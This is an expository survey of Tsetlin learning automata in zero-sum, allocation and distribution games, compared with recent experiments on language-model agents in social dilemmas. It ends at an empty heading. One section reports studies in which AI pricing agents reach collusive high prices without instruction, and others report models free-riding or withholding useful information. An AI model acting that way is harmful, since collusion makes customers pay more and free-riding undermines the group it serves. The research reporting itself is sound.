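In game 1, A can guarantee at least 0.6 by going up, and B can hold A to at most 0.6 by going right. This pair of actions is a *saddle point*, and 0.6 is the *value* of the game. Game 2 has no saddle point. The most that A can guarantee with a single action is 0.3, the lower value, and the least that B can hold A to with a single action is 0.8, the upper value. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that the two values become equal if the players may choose at random. If A goes up with probability 7/12, it wins 0.55 of the trials on average whatever B does, and B can hold A to that average by choosing left or right with equal probability, so the value of game 2 is 0.55.

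The easiest opponent to analyse never learns and chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Tsetlin (1963) treated this case in a short paper, *Remark on a finite-automaton game with an opponent using a mixed strategy*. Each of the automaton's actions then has a constant chance of a penalty, so the results already proved for stationary environments apply. Suppose B goes left on 80 per cent of trials in game 2. A's penalty probabilities are 0.3 for up and 0.66 for down, and a linear tactic automaton of depth 4 wins 0.686 of the trials, well above the value of the game. If B chooses left and right equally often, both of A's actions win with probability 0.55, so every design of automaton does equally well.

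Two automata that both learn can miss the value even if the game has a saddle point. Suppose two linear tactic automata with very deep memories play game 1. A wins more than half the time when it goes up, so it moves deeper into that action and stays there. B then faces penalty probabilities of 0.7 on the left and 0.6 on the right. Because both are above one half, the formula for unlimited memory gives average stays of 2.5 trials on the left and 5 on the right. B therefore spends a third of its time on the left, which is the wrong action, and A wins 0.633 of the trials instead of 0.6. The same happens in every zero-sum game of this kind whose value is not exactly one half. One side must then lose more often than it wins even if it plays perfectly, which violates the condition that Tsetlin's design needs. Dimitrichenko correctly writes that two automata in a game with a saddle point create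 a stationary environment for each other, in which more memory makes them behave better, but the losing side still falls short of the best play however much memory it has.

Krinsky's automaton does not need the condition. If B uses this design, it stays on the right (7/6)^n times as long as on the left, so A's winnings fall towards 0.6 as the memory depth n grows. Krinsky (1966), in *Zero-Sum Games for Two Asymptotically Optimal Sequences of Automata*, proved more generally that for a large class of asymptotically optimal designs, the winnings in the limit of deep memory lie between the lower and upper values of the game. If the game has a saddle point, these values are equal, so the winnings approach the value of the game.

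Without one, the theorem is much weaker. In game 2 it allows winnings anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Krinsky also found that within these limits the result depends mainly on the design of the automata and only weakly on the game. Two deep linear tactic automata show how this can happen. Every trial that moves one of them a state deeper moves the other a state back. Starting from up and left, A mostly wins, so B eventually switches to right. Now A mostly loses and eventually switches to down. Then B loses and returns to left, A loses and returns to up, and the cycle repeats. On each leg the loser must move back through all n states of its memory, which takes about n more penalties than rewards. A wins two legs and loses two in each cycle, so its rewards and penalties nearly cancel, and its winnings approach 0.5 as memory deepens, whatever the exact probabilities are. In game 2 its winnings fall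 from 0.547 at depth 1 to 0.509 at depth 10, so extra memory moves A further from the game's value of 0.55.

A would win even less if both players were deep Krinsky automata. The loser would then switch actions only after n penalties in a row. This takes longest at up and right, where the loser's penalty probability is 0.7, the lowest of the four combinations of actions. As n grows, the pair spends more of its time there, and A's winnings fall slowly towards 0.3.

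*Two-automata games* (1974) identifies this failure to reach von Neumann's value as the weakness of Krylov and Tsetlin's model. It proposes another kind of automaton that reaches the value in two-action games that meet a certain condition. Variable-structure automata also did better, at least on average. Viswanathan and Narendra (1974), in *Games of Stochastic Automata*, showed that two ε-optimal learners reach the value if the game has a saddle point. The winnings oscillated around the value in their simulations of games without one. Nazin and Poznyak (1977), in *On a stochastic zero sum game of two automata*, added regularisation, a correction that makes a learning problem better behaved, and gave conditions under which the learning converges with probability 1.

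### Ten swindlers and one rich district

In the allocation game, players compete for sites instead of fighting a single opponent, and players on the same site split its yield equally. The game goes back to *On certain classes of games and robot games* (Gelfand, Pyatetskii-Shapiro and Tsetlin, 1963). Varshavsky and Pospelov explain it with *The Little Golden Calf*, a satirical Soviet novel in which swindlers travel the country posing as sons of a revolutionary hero and collecting money from officials. The swindlers agree to take one district each, but one of them, Panikovsky, draws a poor district and eventually breaks the pact.

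Suppose there are ten swindlers and more than ten districts. One district yields 100 roubles a month and each of the others yields 40. If two swindlers share the rich district and the other eight have a poor one each, nobody can gain by moving alone. A swindler who left the rich district would drop from 50 roubles to at most 40, one who joined it would drop from 40 to 33⅓, and one who joined another swindler in a poor district would get 20. This arrangement is a Nash point, and it yields 2 × 50 + 8 × 40 = 420 roubles in total, or an average of 42 per swindler. With twelve poor districts, there are 898,128,000 such arrangements, which differ only in which swindler works in which district.

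The highest possible total is 460 roubles, with one player in the rich district and nine in poor ones. This arrangement doesn't last, because any of the nine can raise his income from 40 to 50 by moving to the rich district. His move cuts the income of the player already there from 100 to 50. The rich district still yields 100 in total, so the group loses the 40 roubles from the district he left. If the two players could negotiate, the one in the rich district could pay the other 10 roubles a month to stay away, or they could take turns there and average 70 each. A *common fund*, which pools all gains and divides them equally, would also remove the reason to move. The automata cannot agree to any of this because they don't know of each other's existence.

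Varshavsky and Pospelov turn incomes into probabilities so that automata can play. A player wins or loses 200 roubles on each trial, and the chance of winning is set so that the average equals the player's income. An income of 100 roubles means winning 75 per cent of the time, and one of 40 means winning 60 per cent. All the penalty probabilities are then at most one half, so a linear tactic automaton can do well. The table uses the earlier formula for the average length of a visit to show how long the automaton would stay in each situation if no other player moved.

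| Situation | Income in roubles | Penalty probability | Trials per visit, depth 4 | Trials per visit, depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone in the rich district | 100 | 0.25 | 160 | 118,000 |
| One of two in the rich district | 50 | 0.375 | 27 | 658 |
| Alone in a poor district | 40 | 0.4 | 20 | 283 |
| One of three in the rich district | 33⅓ | 0.417 | 17 | 168 |
| One of two in a poor district | 20 | 0.45 | 12 | 64 |

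At depth 4, the visits in the last four rows differ little, so the automata keep moving around and crowding each other. At depth 10, crowded districts lose players much faster than the others, and the group spends more of its time near the Nash point. Deeper memory does not bring the group to the maximum of 460, because a player that enters the rich district when one other is there stays longer than it would in a poor district, which returns the group to 420.

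### Simulations in 1964 and 2024

Ginsburg, Krylov and Tsetlin (1964), in *Example of a game of many identical automata*, ran the allocation game on a computer to study which states and equilibrium points appear, with and without a common fund. Summarising research on the game, Varshavsky and Pospelov report that the average gain per player rises with memory depth and tends to the value of the Nash point, 42 roubles in the example. They treat depth as a crude measure of intelligence because it determines how much experience an automaton can average over.

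They also point out that the arrangement partly repairs itself. If a player drops out, the others move until the empty site is one of the poorest. They quote a Russian saying about this, "Manager fired, janitor wanted". If one of the two swindlers in the rich district retires, somebody from a poor district takes his place, and the total falls by only 40 roubles, although the retired swindler had been earning 50. Ginzburg and Tsetlin (1965), in *Some Examples of Simulation of the Collective Behavior of Automata*, studied the reliability of groups in a related game and used simulated automata to share out a computer's resources in a simple case.

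Dimitrichenko reran the allocation game in 2024 with four automata and ten sites, whose values ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The best four sites add up to 3.0. The next table gives the group's total for linear tactic automata. The last column gives the average time a single automaton took to pass through all ten sites from worst to best. Dimitrichenko used this time to decide how long to run the group.

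| Memory depth | Group total | Trials for one automaton to pass through all sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 74 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 3,761 |
| 5 | 2.92 | 3.6 million |
| 7 | 2.97 | 927 million |

Deeper memory did raise the total, and the designs of Krinsky, Robbins and Krylov gave similar results. But the last two steps of depth raised the total by only 2 per cent while making the run about 250 times longer. Most of that time is a single stay on the best site, where an automaton of depth 7 gets a penalty on one trial in twenty and stays for almost a billion trials on average. Dimitrichenko concludes that more complex automata would add little.

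The experiment could not show the automata settling for less than the highest total payoff, because its Nash point gives that total. Two players sharing the best site would get at most 0.45 each, less than the 0.6 available on the fourth-best site, so each player does better on a separate site. A harder test would have included one site so rich that players gained by sharing it, even though spreading out would give a higher total.

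### When independent learners reach equilibrium

The allocation game is unusually favourable to learners who look only at their own rewards, so it does not show that such learners will find a Nash point in other games. Each arrangement of players has a sum that includes, for every occupied site, what one player would get there alone, what each of two would get, and so on up to the number actually there. In the swindlers' game this sum is 460 with one player in the rich district, 100 + 50 + 8 × 40 = 470 with two, and about 463 with three. When one player moves, the sum changes by exactly as much as that player's own income. If players keep moving one at a time, each to increase their own income, the sum rises with every move, and because there are finitely many arrangements, the moves must end at a Nash point. Game theorists call games with such a sum *potential games*.

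Zero-sum games without a saddle point have no such sum, and self-interested moves can repeat in a cycle. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which A wins if both players show the same side of a coin and B wins if they differ. Two automata of depth 1 repeat the four combinations in a fixed order forever. Each wins half the time, which is the value of the game, and shows heads half the time, as von Neumann's solution requires. But that solution is to choose at random, which neither automaton does, so an opponent that noticed the pattern could win every round.

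Modern learning algorithms have the same problem. Many have *no regret*, meaning that over a long run they do almost as well as the best single action would have done against the same moves by the opponent. If two such learners play a zero-sum game, A's average winnings cannot end up far below the game's value, because some single action always earns at least that value against B's average behaviour. The same argument applied to B shows that A's winnings cannot end up far above it. The players' average strategies therefore approach equilibrium. But the strategies they use at any given moment need not approach it, as *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) notes of two standard methods. *The Harder Path* (2026) makes the stronger claim that in general the strategies played do not approach an equilibrium.

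Tsetlin's automata lack even the weaker guarantee. In the deep-memory circuit of game 2, B goes right on about 53 per cent of trials. If A had always gone down against those same moves, it would have won 0.571 of the trials instead of 0.5. A's regret stays at about 0.07 per trial however long the game lasts.

Researchers now look for algorithms whose latest strategies converge to equilibrium, as well as their averages. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* and *The Harder Path* both study players who learn separately and see only their own payoffs, as Krylov and Tsetlin's automata did. A 2023 result showed that the distance from equilibrium in such games can shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, and *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* proves a rate of about T^(−1/4) for a wider class of games. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games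 with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reaches T^(−1/2) for players who can also see what the opponent did. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of equilibrium would take 10^16 rounds at the first rate, 10^8 at the second and 10^4 at the third. A learner that sees its opponent's moves therefore has a much better guarantee than one that sees only its payoffs and cannot tell whether they come from an opponent or from chance.

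This is the strongest grade of match, but it applies only to the problem. A proof that no learner with this information can beat a certain rate would also apply to a Tsetlin automaton, which is one such learner. The positive results are for particular algorithms that keep and adjust probabilities, and they don't show that a linear tactic automaton converges.

### Learners that keep prices high

If two firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheaper one, each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to cost. That competitive price is the Nash point of a single round. Firms that agree to charge more are colluding, which competition law forbids. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Fish and colleagues, who use the term *autonomous algorithmic collusion* for prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms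 reach without being designed to collude. This is a clear case of multi-agent risk, because the algorithms' interaction makes customers of all the firms pay more.

Even Tsetlin's automata can end up keeping prices high together. Suppose each of two sellers chooses a high or a low price, and a reward stands for a good day's profit. If both prices are high, each seller gets a reward with probability 0.7, and if both are low, with probability 0.3. If they differ, the cheaper seller gets a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1. The low price is better whatever the other seller does, so the only Nash point is for both to choose it. But linear tactic automata don't stay there, because each is penalised on 70 per cent of trials. A seller that raises its price alone soon lowers it again. If both happen to raise their prices at about the same time, they get rewards on 70 per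 cent of trials and move deeper into their states for the high price. At depth 10, an automaton with that reward rate keeps the same action for about 12,000 trials on average, so the pair spends most of its time at the high price. Either seller could raise its reward probability to 0.8 by undercutting the other, but the automata rarely get enough penalties to try it.

This result depends on how often each pair of prices is rewarded. If the automata were also rewarded more than half the time when both set low prices, they could stay at the competitive price just as long. They can settle on any combination of actions in which every player's action succeeds more often than it fails, even if that combination is not a Nash point.

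In 2020, Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment with modern learners, in which pricing programs that used Q-learning learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that such programs can do this without communicating, and that the stability of the result depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. Observation matters because a seller that can see a rival's price cut can retaliate with one of its own, and a rival that expects this has a reason not to cut.

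In the theory of repeated games, such a threat works only if firms value future profits enough. Suppose two firms share a profit of 1 per round at the high price, so each gets ½. A firm that undercuts slightly can take almost the whole 1 for one round, but after that both charge the competitive price and earn nothing. If a firm values each round's profit at β times that of the round before, keeping the high price is worth ½/(1 − β). That is 5 for a firm with β = 0.9 but only 0.83 for one with β = 0.4, so the second firm would gain more by undercutting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) builds a model on this principle and predicts that collusion is harder to sustain between agents that differ in patience. It sets up the corresponding pricing game for agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 and varies how much of their competitors' price history they can see.

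High prices in a repeated game may thus be a Nash equilibrium, held in place by the threat of a price war. If so, the programs have found an equilibrium that is bad for customers, in a larger game whose strategies can depend on past prices. Tsetlin's automata cannot play such strategies, because they receive no information about prices. Separate learners settle above the competitive price in both the Soviet models and the Q-learning experiments, but the mechanisms can differ. A regulator who hid rivals' past prices would prevent retaliation by programs that rely on it, but would not affect the two automata.

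Language-model agents differ more from the Soviet models. Fish and colleagues found that language-model pricing agents can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory, selling several products, divided the market by specialising in different parts of it, without communicating directly. Automata in the allocation game also end up on separate sites, but penalties drive them there one at a time. A language model has been trained on text about cartels, price wars and market sharing before its first round, and its instructions usually mention that it has competitors. It can also predict a rival's likely next move, so neither the formula for the length of a visit nor the comparison of memory depths predicts how long its high prices will last.

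## When better learners make the group worse off

In the allocation game, deeper memory raised the players' average gain towards the value of the Nash point. A site's total yield in that game stays the same however many players share it. With more players than sites, this makes the game trivial, because any arrangement with at least one player on every site gives the highest total. Varshavsky and Pospelov therefore turn to the *distribution game*, in which a player's gain from an action depends on the share of all players who choose it. In this game, deeper memory can lower the average gain.

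### A hundred loggers

Their example has 100 workers who choose freely between two logging sites. If X of them work at site 1 and Y at site 2, the workers at site 1 together earn 400X − 0.02X³ roubles a month, and those at site 2 together earn 280Y − 0.4Y². Each worker's pay is therefore 400 − 0.02X² at site 1 and 280 − 0.4Y at site 2, and it falls at either site as more workers arrive.

With 80 men at site 1 and 20 at site 2, everybody earns 272 roubles. This is the Nash point, because a man who moved from site 2 to site 1 would earn 268.78 and one who moved the other way would earn 271.60.

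The second of these moves would help the group, even though the man leaving site 1 has no reason of his own to make it. He and each of the 20 men he joins would earn 40 kopecks less, a loss of 8.40 roubles in all. But each of the 79 men he leaves behind would earn 3.18 roubles more, or 251 roubles together, so the group's total would rise from 27,200 roubles to 27,443.

Further moves in the same direction keep raising the total until 51 men work at site 1 and 49 at site 2. Together they then earn 30,507 roubles, an average of 305.07, which is 12 per cent more than at the Nash point. Site 1 now pays each man 347.98 roubles and site 2 pays 260.40, so any man at site 2 could gain about 86 roubles by moving. A manager could fix the number of men at each site, but Varshavsky and Pospelov expect that unequal pay for equally efficient work would discourage the men.

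### How learning lowers the average

To let automata play, Varshavsky and Pospelov again turn incomes into probabilities, this time with 400 roubles won or lost on each trial. If x and y are the shares of players at the two sites, the penalty probability is 0.25x² at site 1 and 0.15 + 0.05y at site 2.

Automata of depth 1 change site after every penalty. On each trial, a share 0.25x² of those at site 1 leave, and a share 0.15 + 0.05y of those at site 2 leave. The numbers at the sites stop changing when equally many leave each one:

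0.25x³ = (0.15 + 0.05y) y.

Since y = 1 − x, the solution is x ≈ 0.63. This balance is called the *Antos point*. Out of 100 players, 63 are at site 1 and 37 at site 2, and about six leave each site on every trial. (The book mislabels 0.63, the share of players at site 1, as the share that leaves.) Site 1 pays 320.62 roubles and site 2 pays 265.20, an average of about 300 across all players.

Individual automata keep moving at the Antos point, while no player has an incentive to move at the Nash point. The simplest automata change sites too readily to fully exploit the difference in payoff, which benefits the group in this game.

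Deeper automata leave less often, and the difference in penalties has more effect on where they stay. For linear tactic automata, the number at each site is proportional to T_i, the average length of a visit, which now depends on how crowded the site is. The following table shows the resulting balance for several depths.

| Memory depth | Players at site 1 | Average income in roubles |
|---|---|---|
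| 1 | 63 | 300 |
| 2 | 68 | 295 |
| 4 | 72 | 288 |
| 10 | 76 | 280 |
| Unlimited | 80 | 272 |

Each extra state makes an automaton better at finding the site that pays more, but lowers the group's earnings. At depth 4, site 1 pays 295 roubles and site 2 pays 269. A coin-tosser who joined this group would average 282. The automata average 288, so they behave expediently by Tsetlin's definition. But a large group of only coin-tossers would split evenly between the sites and average 305, so the automata's learning leaves the group worse off.

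The calculation treats the group as a smooth flow of players instead of following each one. Rotenberg (1971) proved in *Behaviour of homogeneous ensembles of finite automata* that a wide class of groups of identical automata can be described this way, provided there are many players. Two sellers with deep memories could settle on high prices, away from the Nash point, because a price cut by one sharply reduced the other's rewards. Among 100 loggers, one man's move changes anyone else's penalty probability by at most half a percentage point, so no such mutual dependence keeps the group at the better split.

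### Games in which memory helps

Deeper memory always moves a large group from the Antos point towards the Nash point. Whether this raises or lowers the average depends on where the best split lies. The table adds two invented games with 100 players, who again win or lose 400 roubles on each trial. The first three numeric columns show how many players are at site 1.

| Pay at site 1; pay at site 2 | Antos point | Nash point | Best split | Average at Antos point | Average at Nash point | Highest average |
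|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 − 0.02X²; 280 − 0.4Y | 63 | 80 | 51 | 300 | 272 | 305 |
| 300; 340 − 2Y | 59 | 80 | 90 | 282 | 300 | 302 |
| 340 − X; 265 − 1.5Y | 61 | 90 | 75 | 251 | 250 | 256 |

In the loggers' game, the Antos point lies between the best split and the Nash point, so learning takes the group away from the best split from the start. In the game where site 1 always pays 300, the Nash point lies between the Antos point and the best split. Automata with shallow memory overcrowd site 2 in this game. Deeper memory corrects most of the overcrowding but never brings the group to the best split.

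In the last game, the best split of players lies between the Antos and Nash points, so the group passes through it as memory deepens. Automata of depth 4 settle with almost exactly 75 players at site 1. Deeper ones go past that split, and with unlimited memory the group earns slightly less than it did at depth 1. Varshavsky and Pospelov consider this case the most interesting because players with finite memory reach the maximum without pooling their gains.

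A designer therefore cannot tell from tests of single automata which depth is best for the group. In the loggers' game, a group of depth-10 automata earns 20 roubles less per automaton than a group of depth-1 automata, although the deeper automaton does better alone.

### Correcting the game with a tax

Varshavsky and Pospelov propose changing the players' incomes rather than the players. In the loggers' game, they take a total of 2,250 roubles a month from the men at site 1 and give it to the men at site 2. This tax doesn't change the total income for any given split, so the best split is still 51 and 49, but it does change what each man gains by moving.

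With 50 men at each site, the tax takes 45 roubles from each man at site 1, who would otherwise earn 350, and adds 45 to the 260 of each man at site 2. Everybody then earns 305 roubles, only seven kopecks below the highest possible average. Equal pay makes this a Nash point. Because the two groups are also equally large and have equal penalty probabilities, it is the Antos point too, and automata of every depth balance there. (The book's formula for the taxed probabilities contains the constant 0.05625, which should be 0.028125.)

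Whoever sets the tax must know how pay at both sites depends on the number of workers. Varshavsky and Pospelov accept that this requires a central authority, even though the players then act on their own. In most games the authority must also know the players' memory depth. This is hard to see in the loggers' game because its best split is almost even. In the game with pay of 340 − X and 265 − 1.5Y, very deep automata need a transfer of 703 roubles from site 1 to site 2 to reach the best split, while automata of depth 1 need a transfer of 2,906 roubles from site 2 to site 1. A tax designed for one kind of learner would therefore push the other kind further from the best split.

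A fixed total tax can also trap the loggers at site 2. If fewer than 20 of them are at site 1, each one's share of the 2,250 roubles is so large that site 2 pays better, and every departure raises the share of those who remain. If all 100 end up at site 2, they earn 240 roubles each, and none of them will go back alone because he would owe the whole tax. A charge of 90 roubles a head at site 1, with the proceeds shared equally among all 100 men, avoids this trap and also gives everybody 305 roubles at an even split.

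### Free-riding and deliberation in language models

Economists study a similar conflict with the *public goods game*. Suppose each member of a large group has one token to keep or put into a pool, and the experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among everybody. A contributor gets almost none of their token back, so at the Nash point nobody contributes. Each player then ends up with one token, whereas each would have two if everybody contributed.

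Linear tactic automata that won or lost four tokens on each trial would behave here much like the loggers. The same balance calculation gives a contribution rate of 41 per cent at memory depth 1 and 20 per cent at depth 4, and the rate approaches zero as memory deepens. Several recent experiments test whether language models also contribute less as they become more capable or deliberate for longer.

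Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each model played a single round of a four-player public goods game. The pool was doubled and shared equally, so a contributor got back half of its own contribution. The table shows how often the models contributed in 100 trials.

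| Developer | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

Most of these pairs differ in training as well as in deliberation, so the comparison does not show that deliberation caused the drop. Li and Shirado also varied the number of reasoning steps within GPT-4o. The model contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 33 per cent when it went through 15 steps, which is better evidence that deliberation itself reduces contributions.

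Groups of four then played ten rounds. Groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while those made up only of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and shared in what the others gave. GPT-4o also began to contribute less over the rounds. Similarly, a logger who moves to site 1 when it is already too full raises his own pay but lowers the group's total.

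*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player had 20 tokens to divide between itself and a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6. The players also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The prompts gave the rules but no goal.

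The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, which none of the ordinary models did. People in an earlier experiment with the same structure contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

One comparison in these results shows the opposite pattern. The reasoning model o3-mini's contributions rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 across its three settings for how long it deliberates, from lowest to highest. But its income per round fell from 43.7 tokens to 41.5 and then 37.0, which is less than the 40 a group would have earned if nobody had contributed. The likely reason is punishment, which cost the punisher one token and the target three, and became more common relative to rewards at the higher settings. The figures for the highest setting come from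 a single run.

### Evidence against a general rule

Later experiments with more models do not show a steady decline in cooperation as capability grows. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The study measured cooperation mainly with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

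Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its smaller ones about 40 per cent. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did, which suggests that differences in training affect cooperation.

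In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single rounds, all the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. A model given that instruction needs little reasoning to work out that defecting earns it more points, so reasoning may make more difference when the prompt leaves the goal open, as the prompt in *Corrupted by Reasoning* did.

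Some capable models fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by doing so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies, and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Sending information carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many tasks as a program that cooperated perfectly, while the weaker o3-mini managed 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample.

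The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling to do better. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15 per cent. The selfish calculation behind the public goods game cannot explain this, because o3 gained nothing by withholding information.

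When agents share a resource, overuse today also leaves less for tomorrow. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises earlier work with GovSim, a simulation in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents in a simulated fishery write their own rules as short programs and vote on them. The agents often drafted rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Extended reasoning partly reduced this failure, contrary to its effect in most of the public goods experiments.

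Group size can matter as much as the choice of model. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for a game in which players harvest a common stock. If everyone harvests intensively, the stock runs out after one round. When told to serve the group, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote strategies that did well in groups of four but reached only half the possible welfare in groups of 64. Strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with the same instructions, did well at every group size. When simulated users could copy the setups of users who scored higher, selfish instructions came to dominate groups of 64 in all three games tested.

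### Longer histories

The number of past rounds a language model can see is a closer counterpart to memory depth. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied this number from 0 to 80 for seven models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B never contributed when it saw no history. It contributed 75 per cent of the time when it saw two past rounds, but 4 per cent when it saw 80. Cooperation stayed high in the other ten combinations, which included most of the models in the prisoner's dilemma.

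A peak at a short memory resembles the distribution games in which an intermediate depth is best, but the cause is different. Extra depth only lets an automaton average over more of its own rewards and penalties, whereas the language models responded to the content of past moves. A long history still showed them old defections by other players. When Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, much of the cooperation returned.

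Written reasoning often made the effect worse. In the game where the difference was largest, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated every time if it answered directly, and 6.9 per cent of the time if it reasoned first. But the kind of reasoning mattered. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, its contribution rate in the public goods game with 80 rounds of history rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. Most of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to make that choice, along with the reasoning. It also cooperated more in three games the examples did not cover, which suggests it learned something more general.

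A linear tactic automaton has nothing that corresponds to that change. Its depth is a single number, and on its first trial it has no basis for choosing either action. A language model can work out the Nash point of a public goods game from the rules before playing a round. It can also work out that contributing may earn it more if the game continues and others respond in kind. Greater capability makes both calculations easier, and which one guides the model's choice depends on its training, its instructions and the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that reasoning models are better at distinguishing dilemmas that look alike but have different incentives.

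The loggers' tax needs an outside authority that knows how pay depends on crowding. Unlike the automata, the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested could read the payoffs and draft payments themselves. They proposed contracts, in which players promise one another payments that depend on what each of them does, and then voted on the proposals. Like the tax, a contract moves money between players without adding any. On a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates, the average result rose from 0.07 without contracts to 0.80 with them.

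## Shared reward and why simple learners cannot use it

Under a tax or a contract, each player still has its own income. A *common fund* instead gives every player the group's average. This turns the distribution with the highest total gain, called the *maximum-value point*, into a Nash point.

If N players share a total gain G equally, each receives G/N, so a move changes the player's own income by 1/N of the change in the total. At the maximum-value point no move can raise the total, so nobody gains by moving. In the swindlers' game, the total is highest with only one player in the rich district. If a second player joined him, everybody's income, including the second player's, would fall from 46 roubles to 42. Varshavsky and Pospelov add that a shared fund costs something to run and that its members have to trust one another.

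A fund can also create Nash points far from the maximum, because it stabilises any arrangement that no player can improve by switching alone. Thathachar and Arvind (1997), in *Solution of Goore game using modules of stochastic learning automata*, simulated players who all receive the same payoff, which averages 2(x − 0.3)² when a share x of them choose the first action. They get 0.98 if everybody chooses it and 0.18 if nobody does. In a group of four where nobody has chosen it, the first to switch would cut everyone's payoff from 0.18 to 0.005, so the group can stay at 0.18 although everyone would prefer 0.98.

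### The memory threshold

Varshavsky and Pospelov report that in simulations of the allocation game, such as those of Ginsburg and colleagues, a fund raised the automata's average gain if their memories were deep. Below a certain depth, which Varshavsky and Pospelov do not give, automata with a fund earned less than automata without one. Tsetlin called this "the negative effect of levelling and inadequate consciousness", a joke in the language of Soviet labour policy, where "levelling" meant equal pay regardless of work. Varshavsky and Pospelov think the trouble lies in the automata's abilities rather than their consciousness.

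They illustrate it with a young woman who reads instruments at a chemical plant. All the workers get a bonus if the plant's output meets the quality standard. For two months she reads a novel, barely glances at the instruments, and gets her bonus. Then she finishes the book and starts doing her job. That month the output is flawed for reasons unrelated to her instruments, and nobody gets a bonus. She is likely to conclude that the bonus does not depend on what she does.

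The swindlers' game shows how much harder it is to learn from a pooled reward. Suppose two players share the rich district and each of the other eight has a poor district to himself. If a player leaves the rich district for an empty poor one, his own income falls by 10 roubles, from 50 to 40. If the players pool their income, the same move raises his share by 4 roubles, from 42 to 46. But the automata win or lose 200 roubles on every trial, so single results scatter by almost 200 roubles around these averages. The number of trials a player needs to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so he needs about six times as many trials, (10/4)², to detect the pooled difference.

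The table shows how many trials a player needs in each of the two districts for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common test for telling a real difference from chance. The counts are for the case where the other players stay where they are.

| Move to an empty poor district | Change in own income | Trials needed | Change in share of the fund | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rich district, shared by two | −10 | 3,000 | +4 | 19,000 |
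| From a poor district, shared by two | +20 | 800 | +4 | 19,000 |

The second row matters more for shallow automata, which often crowd into the same poor district. Their own incomes give them a fairly clear incentive to spread out, which also helps the group. With a fund, that incentive takes 25 times as long to detect.

These figures assume that each automaton wins or loses separately, with a probability set by the group's average. If the fund instead divided the ten players' actual winnings, much of the chance variation would cancel out, and about 1,900 trials would be enough. But an automaton that can receive only a reward or a penalty cannot use an exact amount. The other players also keep moving, and whenever one occupies or leaves an otherwise empty poor district, everybody's share changes by 4 roubles, as much as the effect of his own behaviour that a player is trying to detect.

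The threshold does not appear in every game. With a fund, all automata of depth 1 are equally likely to change site, so a large group splits evenly between two sites. For the hundred loggers, an even split is almost the best one, and a fund raises the average income at depth 1 from 300 roubles to 305. In the game where site 1 pays 300 and site 2 pays 340 − 2Y, a fund lowers the average from 282 to 270. Pooling harms shallow automata only if they would have reached a better split than half and half by responding to their own incomes.

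### The Goore game

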